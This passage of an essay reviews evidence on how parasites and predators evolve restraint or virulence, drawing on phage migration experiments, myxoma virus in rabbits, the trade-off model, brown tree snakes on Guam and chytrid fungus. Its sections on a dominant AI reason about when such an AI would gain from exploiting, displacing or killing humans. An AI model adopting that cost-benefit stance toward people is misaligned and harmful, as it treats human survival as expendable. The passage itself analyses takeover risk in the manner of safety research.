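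Killing a host can also help the parasite's relatives, because it removes a competitor and frees a place for a healthy newborn. In the model, this was never enough to make local spread favor higher virulence, but local spread produced only modest restraint. In Wild and colleagues' plotted examples, an infected host dies at twice the normal rate when parasites spread everywhere, and at least about 1.7 times the normal rate when they hardly spread at all.

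### Experiments with viruses

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), in a large network of separate small cultures. In some networks phages and bacteria could migrate only between neighboring cultures, and in others between any two. Phages often wiped out a culture, which then needed new arrivals, so some migration was necessary for survival. Too much migration made the populations in different cultures rise and fall together, so all of them could die out at once.

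Two kinds of phage emerged. The ones the researchers called prudent produced more offspring when alone in a culture, but the rapacious ones displaced them wherever the two shared hosts. Prudent phages came to dominate when migration was local, and rapacious phages evolved when it was unrestricted. Since the networks differed only in their pattern of migration, the experiment directly shows that how far phages migrate can determine whether restraint or overexploitation prevails.

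Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, including Kerr, traced the difference to a single gene, *rI*, in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (2010). Phages with mutations in this gene enter and leave their hosts quickly. They outcompete other phages but produce fewer offspring in total because they destroy the bacteria so fast. These mutants were more common under unrestricted migration. If one mutation is enough to turn a prudent phage into a rapacious one, rapacious phages can reappear in any culture at any time. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* adds that spatial structure protects restraint only if dispersal and resettlement renew it before selfish mutants can invade.

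There is some doubt about why the *rI* mutants did well. Phages like T4 normally delay bursting a host if other phages attach to it, and then release many more offspring. The *rI* gene is one of those that make this delay possible. In a mathematical model, Hvid and Mitarai (2024), in *Competitive advantages of T-even phage lysis inhibition in response to secondary infection*, found that the delay gives phages an advantage in well-mixed cultures as well as in spatial ones, partly because fast-killing phages are lost when they attach to cells that are already infected. If so, free movement alone would not explain why rapid killing did well. Rapid killing may be an advantage only when migration keeps bringing phages to fresh bacteria before the old ones run out.

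*Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations* (Yong, 2008) describes a similar experiment on animals by Michael Boots and Michael Mealor. Indian meal moth larvae eat their way through their food, so the researchers made the food harder or softer to control how far the larvae moved. After 40 weeks and eight generations of moths, viruses from the hard food were about a third as infective as those from the soft food. Infectivity is the chance of infecting a larva, so this was restraint toward the moth population, but it does not show whether an infected larva was any better off.

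I think a later experiment with the same moth and virus was inconclusive. Visher (2022), in *Trade-offs and heterogeneities in host-parasite interactions*, a doctoral thesis that Boots supervised, let the virus evolve in boxes of loose or sticky food and then tested it on two inbred lines of moth. On average, the type of food made no detectable difference to how infective the virus was ($p = 0.90$) or how much virus each infected larva produced ($p = 0.81$). But the sticky food, which was supposed to keep larvae in place, left air gaps through which they could probably crawl freely. Infection stayed in the same part of the box more reliably in the loose food, and viruses from loose food had become milder on the moth line they had evolved with. That would fit the theory, although Visher arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and infected larvae were more clustered in the sticky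 food.

The largest effect comes from phage lambda. It can burst the cell it infects, as T4 does, or insert itself into the cell's DNA and be copied whenever the cell divides. In *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015) had ordinary lambda, which kills about 40% of the cells it infects, compete against a mutant that kills 96%. They put equal numbers of cells carrying each phage onto films of uninfected bacteria. They left some films undisturbed, disturbed others for 30 seconds or 24 hours, and mixed others in liquid for 24 hours. They transferred the phages to fresh bacteria on three consecutive days, with six replicates of each treatment.

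After the first day, the mutant had declined about 100-fold relative to ordinary lambda in the undisturbed films and increased about fivefold in the liquid. The two other treatments gave intermediate results. Ordinary lambda won in the undisturbed films largely because cells that carry it resist a second infection, so it surrounds itself with living hosts that the mutant cannot take over. This is closer to defending a resource than to leaving some of it for others. Mixing brings the mutant to unprotected cells, so this defense no longer helps.

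Low infectivity can also evolve for reasons unrelated to saving hosts. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes a phage with a single mutation that made it attach to bacteria more slowly. On a plate, it cleared larger areas and produced more phages per unit of area. Based on a computer model, this may be because a less sticky phage drifts further before it infects a bacterium. Someone who measured only infectivity might call this phage restrained, even though it exploited its hosts more than its rivals did.

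### When local spread does not produce restraint

Keeping an exploiter in one place makes no difference unless its overexploitation ends up harming it. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, separated these two conditions using three strains of *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker. If the resistant strain evolves to grow faster, it displaces the toxin-maker faster, which lets the sensitive strain spread and crowd out the resistant strain.

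The researchers moved the bacteria to fresh food every 12 hours and let a few migrate. At the end, they measured how well the resistant strain competed with its own ancestor. Its growth had stayed slowest where migration was local and the other two strains were present. It evolved faster growth where migration was unrestricted, and also where migration was local but the other strains were absent. Simulations suggested that part of the effect came simply from the division into patches, which slows the spread of any fast grower. In longer simulations, an important share came from patches of fast growers tending to die out.

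In one experiment, scarce hosts made parasites kill faster. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017) used a phage that cannot spread without bursting its host. The team included two of the theorists behind the formula above. They started with fast strains, which took about 29 minutes to kill a host, and slow strains, which took about 37. Each of the 24 populations had 12 wells, each given 100 bacteria and 100 million phages. Half of the populations ran for 8 hours between transfers and half for 24, by which time hosts were much scarcer. Some wells held a single strain, so all their phages were close relatives, and others held one fast and one slow strain.

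After three transfers, phages with scarce hosts took about 28 minutes to kill a host, whether or not the phages in a well were related. Killing was slowest, at about 31 minutes, in phages that evolved with relatives and more plentiful hosts. This is nearly the reverse of what the prudent-parasite idea predicts.

Leggett and colleagues explain that the fast killers were worse at reaching new hosts. When hosts are scarce this is no handicap, and populations of fast killers grew more over 24 hours. Fast killers also outcompete slow ones inside a shared host. So low transmission, the trait that saved the host population, came with a quicker death for each infected cell. When a phage always kills, an infected cell will have no more offspring, so letting it live three minutes longer does not increase the supply of hosts.

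The experimenters acknowledge two limits. They selected among existing strains in which fast killing always went with low transmission, so a strain that was both slow to kill and slow to spread could not appear. They also mixed all 12 wells at every transfer, so they tested scarcity, which is one consequence of local spread, rather than local spread itself. Even so, the experiment shows that a parasite can conserve a population of hosts while harming each infected host more.

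The theory turns out to be less general as well. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, separate selection on a parasite into a part that would be the same in a well-mixed population and a part due to local spread. The local part is

$$(1-P)\,\beta\,\Delta q$$

where $P$ is the chance that an infection travels far away, $\beta$ is the transmission rate, and $\Delta q$ is the change in the number of uninfected neighbors that a new strain leaves around itself. How $\Delta q$ behaves depends on the disease.

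If infected hosts recover without becoming immune, and no hosts are born or die, local spread has no effect on which parasite evolves, because local crowding weakens the advantages of spreading faster and of lasting longer in equal proportion. If infection kills and newborn hosts can settle in the gaps, purely local spread favors milder parasites. This effect shrinks as hosts breed faster and disappears if they fill every gap at once, because there is then no lasting shortage of hosts for the parasite to avoid. When a disease seldom kills, as most human ones do, restraint evolves only if recovery brings long-lasting immunity. Immunity, like host deaths, leaves a parasite with fewer usable hosts nearby.

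Lion and Boots also found that, for diseases that kill, virulence was lowest when all infections were local and highest when some were local and some were distant. Over a wide range of $P$, it was higher than in a completely mixed population. Long-distance infections give a parasite access to fresh hosts. They also make neighboring parasites less closely related, so a parasite gains less by sparing hosts for them. Wild and colleagues saw no such peak in their patch model. If Lion and Boots are right, slightly loosening an exploiter's confinement could do more harm than ending the confinement altogether. They suggest that modern human societies, with mostly local contacts and some long-distance travel, may be in this intermediate range.

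Real populations also differ from one another, unlike the patches in most models. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* presents a theory in which any difference between populations in how much hosts move, how fast they breed, how many an area can support or how quickly they lose immunity favors more virulent parasites.

Natural communities are even more complex. Meijer, Skiadas and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities*, followed the viruses in 20 containers of compost microbes for nearly a year. Every two weeks, ten of the containers received a mixture of viruses and other mobile genetic material pooled from one another, while the other ten did not. A previously unknown phage caused huge outbreaks, at its peak making up 74% of all the DNA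 sequences in one container. Outbreaks were often larger or earlier where viruses could migrate, roughly as one would expect from the laboratory experiments. But the make-up of the bacterial communities changed no more during outbreaks than at other times. The researchers did not measure virulence, and they warn that experiments with one phage and one host still give biologists little ability to predict how viruses behave in complex environments.

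### An AI confined to one world

A dominant AI that could never leave Earth would be like a parasite whose offspring all stay in their home patch, so $d$ would be 0 in the formula of Wild and colleagues. Since its copies act as one, each would count the others' losses as its own. This would make $r$ equal 1 and raise the last bracket to $l$, the full number of parasites in the patch. The AI would then have a stronger reason to hold back than any strain in these experiments had.

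But the bacteria that lived alone in Nahum and colleagues' experiment were confined too, and they evolved no restraint, because growing faster did not come back to harm them. The same goes for cyanobacteria and the oxygen they released. Confinement gives an AI a reason to look after whatever it uses, which may or may not include humans.

A planet also has many separate patches of resources, so an AI could exhaust one fishery or mine and then move to the next, as Huffaker's predatory mites did on their oranges. It would face the full consequences only as it neared the last one. Unlike the mites, which each only had to find their next meal, an AI acting as a single planner would foresee this. But it might still judge that using up most regions was worthwhile as long as enough remained for its own needs.

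I doubt that the peak in virulence at intermediate dispersal carries over to a confined AI that can occasionally get out. The peak arises partly because neighboring parasites become less related, so a parasite that spares its hosts benefits unrelated parasites. An AI that is alone has no such neighbors.

### An AI that can expand

If a dominant AI could move to new territory, including other planets and eventually other stars, it would look more like a rapacious phage under unrestricted migration. By the time it exhausted one place, it would already be established in the next. *Infection in patchy populations* describes a pathogen strain with this way of life, a "fugitive genotype" that was the best at invading newly settled host populations and also good at dispersing to them. The AI may have less reason for restraint the easier it is to move. In the model in *Effect of resistant compartment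 on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations*, virulence rises as migration becomes less of a burden on the hosts that carry the pathogen.

An expanding AI would also resemble a virus at the start of an epidemic. In Berngruber and colleagues' computer model, the more virulent strain increased at first regardless of the amount of mixing, because uninfected hosts were plentiful. Milder strains took over only as those hosts ran out. An AI with a whole galaxy to expand into might stay in that early stage for a very long time.

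The analogy breaks down because a phage shares the losses from overexploitation with other phages, while a dominant AI, like a single owner of all the cod, bears them alone. A rapacious phage does well because it takes bacteria that other phages would otherwise have used. If a dominant AI ruins something valuable on Earth, it still bears the loss after it has expanded elsewhere. Expansion makes that loss small compared with everything else the AI owns, whereas setting $d = 1$ in the formula removes it entirely. An AI that drew equally on a hundred planets would lose 1% of its income by ruining one of them. A selfish AI would still have a reason not to ruin that planet for nothing, but a fairly small gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

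Whether an AI could escape the effects of overexploitation by expanding also depends on what it finds at its destination. A phage that migrates in these experiments arrives among more of the same bacteria, whereas an AI would find no humans on other planets. Even in compost, the phage that Meijer and colleagues studied was about ten times less abundant in communities of a different type than at home, though it invaded five of the six. If an AI needed human work or knowledge, expansion would be an escape only if it brought people along. If it needed only energy and materials, other planets would have plenty, but then humans were never its hosts and only lived on top of resources it wanted.

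Expansion also slows down relative to what the AI already holds. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed through evenly scattered resources, its territory grows with the cube of time. After $t$ years, the share that it adds in the next year is roughly

$$\frac{(t+1)^3 - t^3}{t^3} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

This is about 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. An AI that kept exhausting its old territory would find less and less new territory to replace it, so the case for restraint would get stronger with time. But the AI would start on Earth, so Earth is the first place it might use up.

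A single planner can also hold back where it plans to stay and take everything where it is only passing through. *Social cues drive the evolution of plastic pathogen virulence* models a simple version of this ability, in which pathogens adjust their virulence to social cues. The strains in the phage experiments lacked this ability, and each stayed mild or virulent however many bacteria were left. Evidence that one strain beat the other is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can switch between the two strategies.

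Kerr's experiment would become stronger evidence if the AI's copies stopped acting as one. Even the nearest star is more than four light-years away, so copies in different systems would have to act for years without hearing from each other, and their aims might diverge. If they did, the copies would compete as Kerr's strains did. Those that used their resources fastest to spread could occupy new systems before the more patient copies arrived. Selection at the edge of the expansion would favor the rapacious copies, as it did in Kerr's well-connected cultures, even if the AI that set out from Earth had been a careful manager.

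## Virulence and when a parasite needs its host alive

The phage experiments varied how easily a parasite could reach new hosts. They do not show how much a parasite loses when its host dies, and that loss differs greatly between parasites.

Many people believe that parasites evolve to become harmless, and this was the standard view among biologists for most of the twentieth century. They reason that a parasite that kills its host also loses the place it lives, so in the long run only mild parasites should remain. This is the selection version of the self-undermining argument, applied to disease. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) traces the view to the pathologist Theobald Smith. Its supporters took a deadly disease as a sign that the parasite had only recently begun to infect its host.

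Critics have objected since the 1940s to the belief that parasites evolve toward harmlessness. Experiments never confirmed a universal trend of this kind, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, a 2026 paper. Kun and colleagues list cases with different outcomes. HIV became less virulent in Uganda, stayed the same in Switzerland, and became more virulent in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. Smallpox grew deadlier over the centuries. Ebert and Bull (2008) report that specialists no longer hold the old belief, for both theoretical and empirical reasons. The theoretical reason is that a parasite must multiply inside its host to spread, and multiplying does damage. A parasite that did less damage might keep its host for longer but infect fewer others each day.

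### The trade-off model

In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May put this into a formula for the basic reproduction number $R_0$, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when nobody else has the disease yet:

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta(\alpha)}{\mu+\gamma+\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is virulence, the rate at which the disease kills infected hosts. The transmission rate $\beta(\alpha)$ is the number of new infections that one host causes per day, and it may depend on virulence. Hosts die of other causes at rate $\mu$ and recover at rate $\gamma$. The denominator is therefore the total rate at which infections end, and its reciprocal is the average length of an infection.

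Pugliese explains in *Evolutionary dynamics of virulence* why the strain with the highest $R_0$ wins. Once a strain's prevalence is stable, uninfected hosts are so scarce that each infection leads to exactly one more. A strain with a higher ratio of transmission to losses more than replaces itself under those conditions, so it spreads and the old strain dies out. The result holds only in a well-mixed population where each host carries one strain.

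Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that $\beta = c\sqrt{\alpha}$ for some constant $c$. Then

$$\frac{dR_0}{d\alpha} = \frac{c\,(\mu+\gamma-\alpha)}{2\sqrt{\alpha}\,(\mu+\gamma+\alpha)^2}$$

This is positive when $\alpha$ is below $\mu+\gamma$ and negative above it, so the best virulence is $\alpha = \mu+\gamma$. If an infection would last ten days without any deaths from the disease, $\mu+\gamma$ is 0.1 per day, and so is the best virulence. Infections then last five days on average, and the disease kills half of the hosts it infects, even though the parasite is as restrained as its own interest requires. In *Models of Parasite Virulence*, Frank gets the same halving from a different curve, in which the length of an infection falls linearly as transmission rises.

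The square root is one case of a more general rule. If $\beta = c\alpha^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, the best virulence is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{k}{1-k}\,(\mu+\gamma)$$

and the share of infected hosts that the disease kills works out at exactly $k$. When a 1% increase in virulence brings only 0.1% more transmission, the best strain kills a tenth of its hosts. When it brings 0.9% more, the best strain kills nine in ten.

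At $k = 1$, transmission rises in proportion to virulence, and restraint disappears altogether. The formula becomes

$$R_0 = \frac{c\,\alpha}{\mu+\gamma+\alpha}$$

which keeps rising toward $c$ however large $\alpha$ gets. In the ten-day example, a virulence of 0.1 per day gives half of the maximum, 0.9 gives 90% of it, and 9.9 gives 99%, although by then an infected host lives for only about two and a half hours. Doubling the virulence always doubles transmission, but it never quite halves the length of the infection, because some infections would have ended anyway.

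Pugliese also considers curves on which each increase in harm brings a larger gain than the one before. In that case, a strain that starts below some threshold evolves to become harmless, and one that starts above it evolves to become deadlier without limit.

The parasite needs a living host equally in the proportional and square-root cases, since it cannot spread from a corpse in either. Dependence alone therefore does not produce restraint. Harm must also have diminishing returns, so that beyond some point the parasite loses more than it gains by doing a little more damage.

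The model assumes one strain per host, which is the condition most favorable to restraint. Frank points out that two strains in the same host face a tragedy of the commons. A dominant AI would not have this problem.

### Myxoma virus and the rabbit

The most famous case of declining virulence began in 1950, when Australian researchers tried to control wild European rabbits by infecting some with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley. The virus causes only a harmless skin tumor in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the virus seemed to die out, then reappeared in December and spread across much of southeastern Australia. It killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, and some local populations fell by 99% or more.

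Mosquitoes carry the virus on their mouthparts after biting through infected skin. The original strain killed a rabbit in about 10 to 12 days, which left mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus. Within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains dominated in the field, even though people kept releasing the virulent one. The milder strains still killed 90 to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly.

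The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues tracked the change by testing field viruses on laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species but had not evolved any resistance. They sorted the viruses into five grades:

| Grade | Share of infected laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–28 days |
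| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

For the next 30 years, most Australian field viruses were of grade 3. Experiments with mosquitoes showed why both extremes did badly. Grade 1 viruses killed the rabbit too soon, while the rabbit's immune system quickly brought grade 5 viruses under control. Mild viruses therefore had less time to spread, as well as spreading less readily. In the formula, the recovery rate $\gamma$ rises as virulence falls. This is the version of the trade-off that Anderson and May first supported with myxoma data.

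In experiments with fleas, the best sources of infection were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that survived were poor sources, whichever virus they had, so the case looks even less like one of sparing the host.

Something similar happened in Europe after a French landowner infected two rabbits in 1952. Britain lost an estimated 99% of its wild rabbits and France 90 to 95%. By 1962, 64% of the 222 British viruses that researchers tested were grade 3. But grade 2 viruses remained common in Britain, and by 1981 they made up nearly 36% of the samples.

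The rabbits were also evolving resistance. Researchers infected successive generations of rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales with the same grade 3 strain, and the death rate fell from 90% to 26% in seven years. Resistant rabbits clear a mild virus quickly, so a virus must be more virulent to persist in them as long as it did in earlier generations. This probably explains why grade 3 viruses were the most common in the field even though grade 4 viruses spread best among laboratory rabbits.

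Andrew Read, who has studied the virus for years, recalls in Penn State's *Rabbit virus has evolved to become more deadly, new research finds* that scientists at the time thought the decline in virulence was inevitable. But the decline did not last. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most of the 1990s viruses tested on laboratory rabbits without resistance caused a lethal collapse of the immune system similar to septic shock, which viruses from the 1950s had not done.

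Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, then tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015. In a direct comparison of two lines of laboratory rabbits, seven of these viruses killed 41 of 42 susceptible rabbits and 35 of 42 partly resistant ones, including those the researchers put down. The mildest virus accounted for most of the difference, killing five of six susceptible rabbits and none of the partly resistant ones. The researchers warn that the old and new grades are not directly comparable, because the modern viruses often kill by letting bacteria overrun the body. British viruses diverged too. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that those collected between 2008 and 2013 ranged from grade 1 to grade 5.

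Australian rabbits' resistance to myxomatosis may have depended on more than an arms race between virus and host. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, put 45 years of tests on a single scale and found that resistance rose quickly in the first ten years, leveled off for ten to fifteen, and rose again after the authorities introduced European rabbit fleas to spread the virus. Cooke and colleagues conclude that insects and food supply also mattered.

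Myxoma is good evidence that selection can disfavor parasites that kill too fast, but it gives little reason to think selection protects hosts. In the early 1990s, after four decades of coevolution, rabbit numbers were still perhaps 5% of their former level in Australia's farming regions and 25% in its rangelands. The later rise in virulence also suggests that resistance can end up hurting the weaker party. If people made themselves harder to exploit but couldn't stop a dominant AI, harsher exploitation might become the policy that benefited it most.

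### When the host's death costs little

When a host dies, the parasite loses only the infections that this host would still have caused. Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, calculates how small that loss can be. Let $F$ be the infection fatality rate, the share of all infections that end in death from the disease. Deaths then reduce $R_0$ by exactly the fraction $F$, compared with an otherwise identical strain that never kills. If recovery rates are equal, a deadlier strain spreads when

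$$\frac{\Delta F}{1-F_o} < \frac{\Delta\beta}{\beta_m}$$

where $F_o$ is the old strain's fatality rate, $\Delta F$ the increase in fatality, $\Delta\beta$ the increase in transmission, and $\beta_m$ the new strain's transmission rate. A cold virus that kills almost nobody would benefit from a mutation that raised transmission by 10% even if it also killed up to 9% of the people infected, which is about as deadly as the 2003 SARS virus.

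No cold virus has done this, so Kennedy concludes that something other than host death must be holding such viruses back. The suggested explanation is that people who feel sick stay at home and others avoid them. If so, much of the mildness of human diseases comes from the hosts' ability to cut the parasite off, which people might be unable to do to a dominant AI.

A host's death also does a parasite little harm if it comes late. According to Kun and colleagues, COVID-19 deaths do not shorten the infectious period, so they put almost no pressure on the virus to become milder. Some viruses, including Ebola and Nipah, can also spread from corpses. In Marek's disease, a viral disease of poultry, people removed the disadvantage of virulence by vaccinating. The vaccine keeps birds alive but does not stop them from passing on the virus, so strains that kill unvaccinated birds quickly can persist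 in vaccinated flocks.

Some parasites have to kill to spread, like phages that must burst a bacterium to leave it. Another is the baculovirus that infects gypsy moth caterpillars. It dissolves the dead caterpillar's skin and spills onto leaves and bark, where later caterpillars eat it. Its protein-coated particles can survive on bark for eight or nine months, until the next generation hatches.

Fleming-Davies and Dwyer (2015), in *Phenotypic Variation in Overwinter Environmental Transmission of a Baculovirus*, looked for a limit on how harmful this virus can become. They let caterpillars infected with 16 field strains dissolve on pieces of oak bark, had moths lay eggs there, and followed 26,425 newly hatched caterpillars. The strains that killed more of them also caused more very early deaths, before the virus had produced any infectious particles. Excessive virulence therefore reduces even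 this virus's transmission, but it does so by killing caterpillars too soon, so this limit doesn't favor strains that let caterpillars live.

A parasite that survives for a long time outside the body can also spread after its host dies, because its offspring stay infectious until they reach another host. Biologists call this idea the "curse of the pharaoh", after the legend of deadly tombs. In mathematical models it holds only under certain conditions, for instance if the disease has not yet reached a steady level or if several strains can infect one host. The evidence is mixed. Walther and Ewald compared 16 human respiratory parasites in 2004 and found that those that survive longest outside the body, such as smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium, tend to kill more people. But De Paepe and Taddei found the reverse in 16 phages that infect *E. coli*.

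The biologist Paul Ewald made a similar argument about insect-borne diseases, since a mosquito can still bite a patient too ill to get out of bed. Later models showed that the argument doesn't always hold, because it depends on how transmission changes as the patient gets worse. Myxoma is a partial counterexample. Insects carry it, yet it became milder at first, because they pick it up from a rabbit's infected skin and a rabbit that dies early gives them few chances to do so. Biologists once attributed Britain's deadlier strains to fleas that left a rabbit only when it died, but later work showed that fleas move freely between living rabbits.

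### How well the trade-off holds

The well-known trade-off model has limited experimental support. Kun and colleagues describe a meta-analysis which found that parasites that multiply faster do more harm and spread more easily. Gains in transmission seemed to level off as virulence rose, but this was not statistically significant. Only nine studies examined the direct link between transmission and virulence, and that link was not significant either. The evidence is therefore weakest for diminishing returns, the part of the model that leads to restraint.

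The model works best for diseases that kill most untreated hosts, where death should matter most according to Kennedy's formula. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* (2025) calls HIV one of the few demonstrated cases of a trade-off between transmission and virulence. Untreated people with more virus in their blood are more infectious but develop AIDS sooner. The paper also argues that slightly harmful mutations in the virus can help explain how its severity has changed, so mildness need not always be an adaptation. Another 2025 study, *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, stresses that virulence depends on the host's defenses and tolerance as well as on the parasite, as the two lines of laboratory rabbits also showed.

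The model's arithmetic still holds, and it would apply equally to an AI that could calculate its own best policy. But nobody can assume diminishing returns in a new case, because the shape of the curve probably depends on what the stronger party takes. An AI that overworked people would soon get little more out of them because they would be exhausted. If it took their land, the second hectare might be worth about as much to it as the first.

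### Income from the living or a single gain from the dead

A small change to the model covers parasites that profit from the host's death. Suppose the stronger party receives $b$ per year for as long as the weaker one lives, and a single gain $B$ if it kills it. It kills at rate $\alpha$, and the arrangement would otherwise end at rate $m$, for whatever reason. If $b$ and $B$ do not depend on $\alpha$, the total it can expect is

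$$W = \frac{b+\alpha B}{m+\alpha}$$

This total rises with $\alpha$ if $B$ is greater than $b/m$ and falls if $B$ is smaller. Since $1/m$ is how long the arrangement would last on average, $b/m$ is everything the stronger party would get by leaving the weaker one alone. If the arrangement would last 20 years, the stronger party gains more by killing only when the single gain is worth more than 20 years of income. The stronger party therefore does best either by never killing or by killing as fast as it can.

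For the baculovirus, $b$ is zero, because a living caterpillar spreads nothing. For a cold virus, $B$ is close to zero. A dominant AI could be in either position. If it relied on people to run power stations or to supply knowledge it lacked, it would keep benefiting as long as they lived. If it mainly wanted the atoms in their bodies, the land under their cities and the metal in their buildings, it could take most of that once, and living people would be in the way. What would such an AI gain from humans staying alive, and would that be worth more to it than taking their bodies, land and materials once?

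## Dependence on the weaker party and how long it lasts

What a dominant AI would gain from leaving humans alive depends on its relationship to them. Humans might supply something it needs, as rabbits do for myxoma virus. They might compete with it for land and energy, as wolves compete with shepherds for sheep. Or they might be bystanders, like ants on a building site, which the builders neither need nor compete with but may well kill.

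The formula for income from the living applies to all three relations with one addition, the cost $C$ of doing the killing. The stronger party gains by killing when

$$B - C > \frac{b}{m}$$

where $b$ is the yearly income from a living victim, $B$ the single gain from its death, and $1/m$ the number of years the arrangement would otherwise last. For a source, $b$ is positive, and this is the only case in which the victim's survival brings in anything. A rival has a negative $b$, because each year it lives costs the stronger party something. If that cost is 1 a year and the rivalry would last 20 years, killing is worthwhile at any price below 20, even if the body and land are worthless. For a bystander, $b$ is about zero, so the stronger party comes out ahead whenever the land is worth more than the trouble of clearing it.

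Prudent predation and virulence theory apply only when the stronger party depends on the weaker one as a resource. In both, a predator or parasite holds back because harm now leaves it with less prey or fewer hosts later. A wolf has no such reason to spare a coyote, which eats some of the same food, and a mold has no such reason to stop poisoning the bacteria around it.

### Predators with another source of food

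Being a source is not enough to protect a species if the stronger party can live on something else. The ecologist Robert Holt worked out why in 1977. Suppose a predator lives on a hardy staple prey and also eats a vulnerable one. If the staple is its only food, the number of predators settles at

$$P^* = \frac{r_S}{a_S}\left(1 - \frac{m_P}{e\,a_S K_S}\right)$$

where $r_S$ is how fast the staple prey grows when rare, $K_S$ its carrying capacity, and $a_S$ the predator's attack rate on it. The predator turns food into offspring with efficiency $e$ and dies at rate $m_P$. The vulnerable prey, when rare, grows at the rate $r_V - a_V P^*$. If this is negative, the vulnerable prey dies out.

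Suppose the vulnerable prey could grow by 50% a year without predators, and the predators kill it at a rate of 80% a year. Its numbers then halve about every 2.3 years, and a population of 10,000 falls to one in about 31 years. The kill rate doesn't drop as the prey becomes scarce, because the staple keeps the predators numerous. Predators that ate only the vulnerable prey would starve as it ran out, and the kill rate would fall.

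$P^*$ does not depend on the vulnerable prey, so once that prey is gone there are exactly as many predators as if it had never existed. The predators would all have had more food if they had spared it, but they were in the same position as the cod fishers.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake, a native of Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands, reached Guam by accident during or shortly after the Second World War. By the 1980s it had spread through every land habitat on the island, and *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* gives peak densities of more than 50 snakes per hectare. In 1987 the biologist Julie Savidge argued that the snake was responsible for the disappearance of Guam's birds, which people had for years blamed on pesticides or disease. She based this partly on evidence that birds vanished from each part of the island as the snakes arrived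 there.

The main quantitative study, *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), uses surveys from 1976 to 1998 and concludes that snakes severely affected 17 of 18 native bird species. Among native and introduced birds together, 12 species had probably stopped breeding on the main island, and eight more had declined by at least 90%. At one 100-hectare forest site, a decline of that size took 1.6 years on average.

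Other biologists count 13 of 22 native breeding species as lost, or ten of the 12 that lived in the forest. The figures differ mostly because biologists include different species, for example different seabirds and wetland birds. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* treats all the native forest birds as gone or "functionally extinct", meaning too rare to play their former part in the forest. Fewer species went extinct worldwide, because several of Guam's lost birds also lived on other islands, and zoos saved the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher. The Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else and is extinct.

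The snakes outlasted the birds because they also eat lizards and rodents. Five months after a poisoning campaign had reduced the number of snakes in one area, Boback, Nafus and colleagues encountered small mammals there 22 times as often as before (*Invasive brown treesnakes (Boiga irregularis) move short distances*, 2022). So the snakes had been eating a great many rodents without wiping them out.

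Losing the birds probably did harm the snakes somewhat. Large snakes are now most common around towns, where there is more prey, according to *Gape‐limited invasive predator frequently kills avian prey*. But the loss never came close to threatening the snakes' survival. Some of the killing doesn't even benefit them, because they often kill birds too large to swallow, according to the same paper. About 1,500 Micronesian starlings remain, mainly on an air base where people trap snakes, and they nest in places such as streetlamp posts and nest boxes. Even there, between 75% and 95% of fledglings die in the first weeks after leaving the nest, mainly because of snakes and cats. The snakes show no restraint, and the starlings survive because there are places that snakes seldom reach.

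The loss of birds also harmed Guam's trees. About 70% of the native tree species in the island's limestone forest rely mainly on birds to spread their seeds. Researchers compared two of these species on Guam and three nearby islands, and estimated that the loss of birds had cut the number of new seedlings by 61 to 92%. The trees bear that loss, with no apparent effect on the snake.

### The chytrid fungus and its reservoir hosts

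*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a chytrid fungus, infects the skin of amphibians and disrupts the balance of salts in their blood until the heart stops. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5% of known amphibian species. They presumed 90 of these extinct, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%.

Max Lambert and colleagues disputed the figure of 501 in 2020. They accepted that the disease was a serious threat but called the data and methods behind the count deficient, and said that nobody knew which species it had affected or how many. The count is difficult partly because many frogs vanished in the 1970s and 1980s, before anyone had identified the fungus, so researchers have to infer the cause from the timing, the place and what happened to related species. Scheele's team replied that this kind of evidence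 is legitimate and stood by its number. Local records are more reliable. Biologists had already studied the frogs at El Copé in Panama for years when the fungus arrived there in 2004. Andrew Crawford and colleagues later concluded that 30 of the site's 74 amphibian species had disappeared, including five that nobody had yet named.

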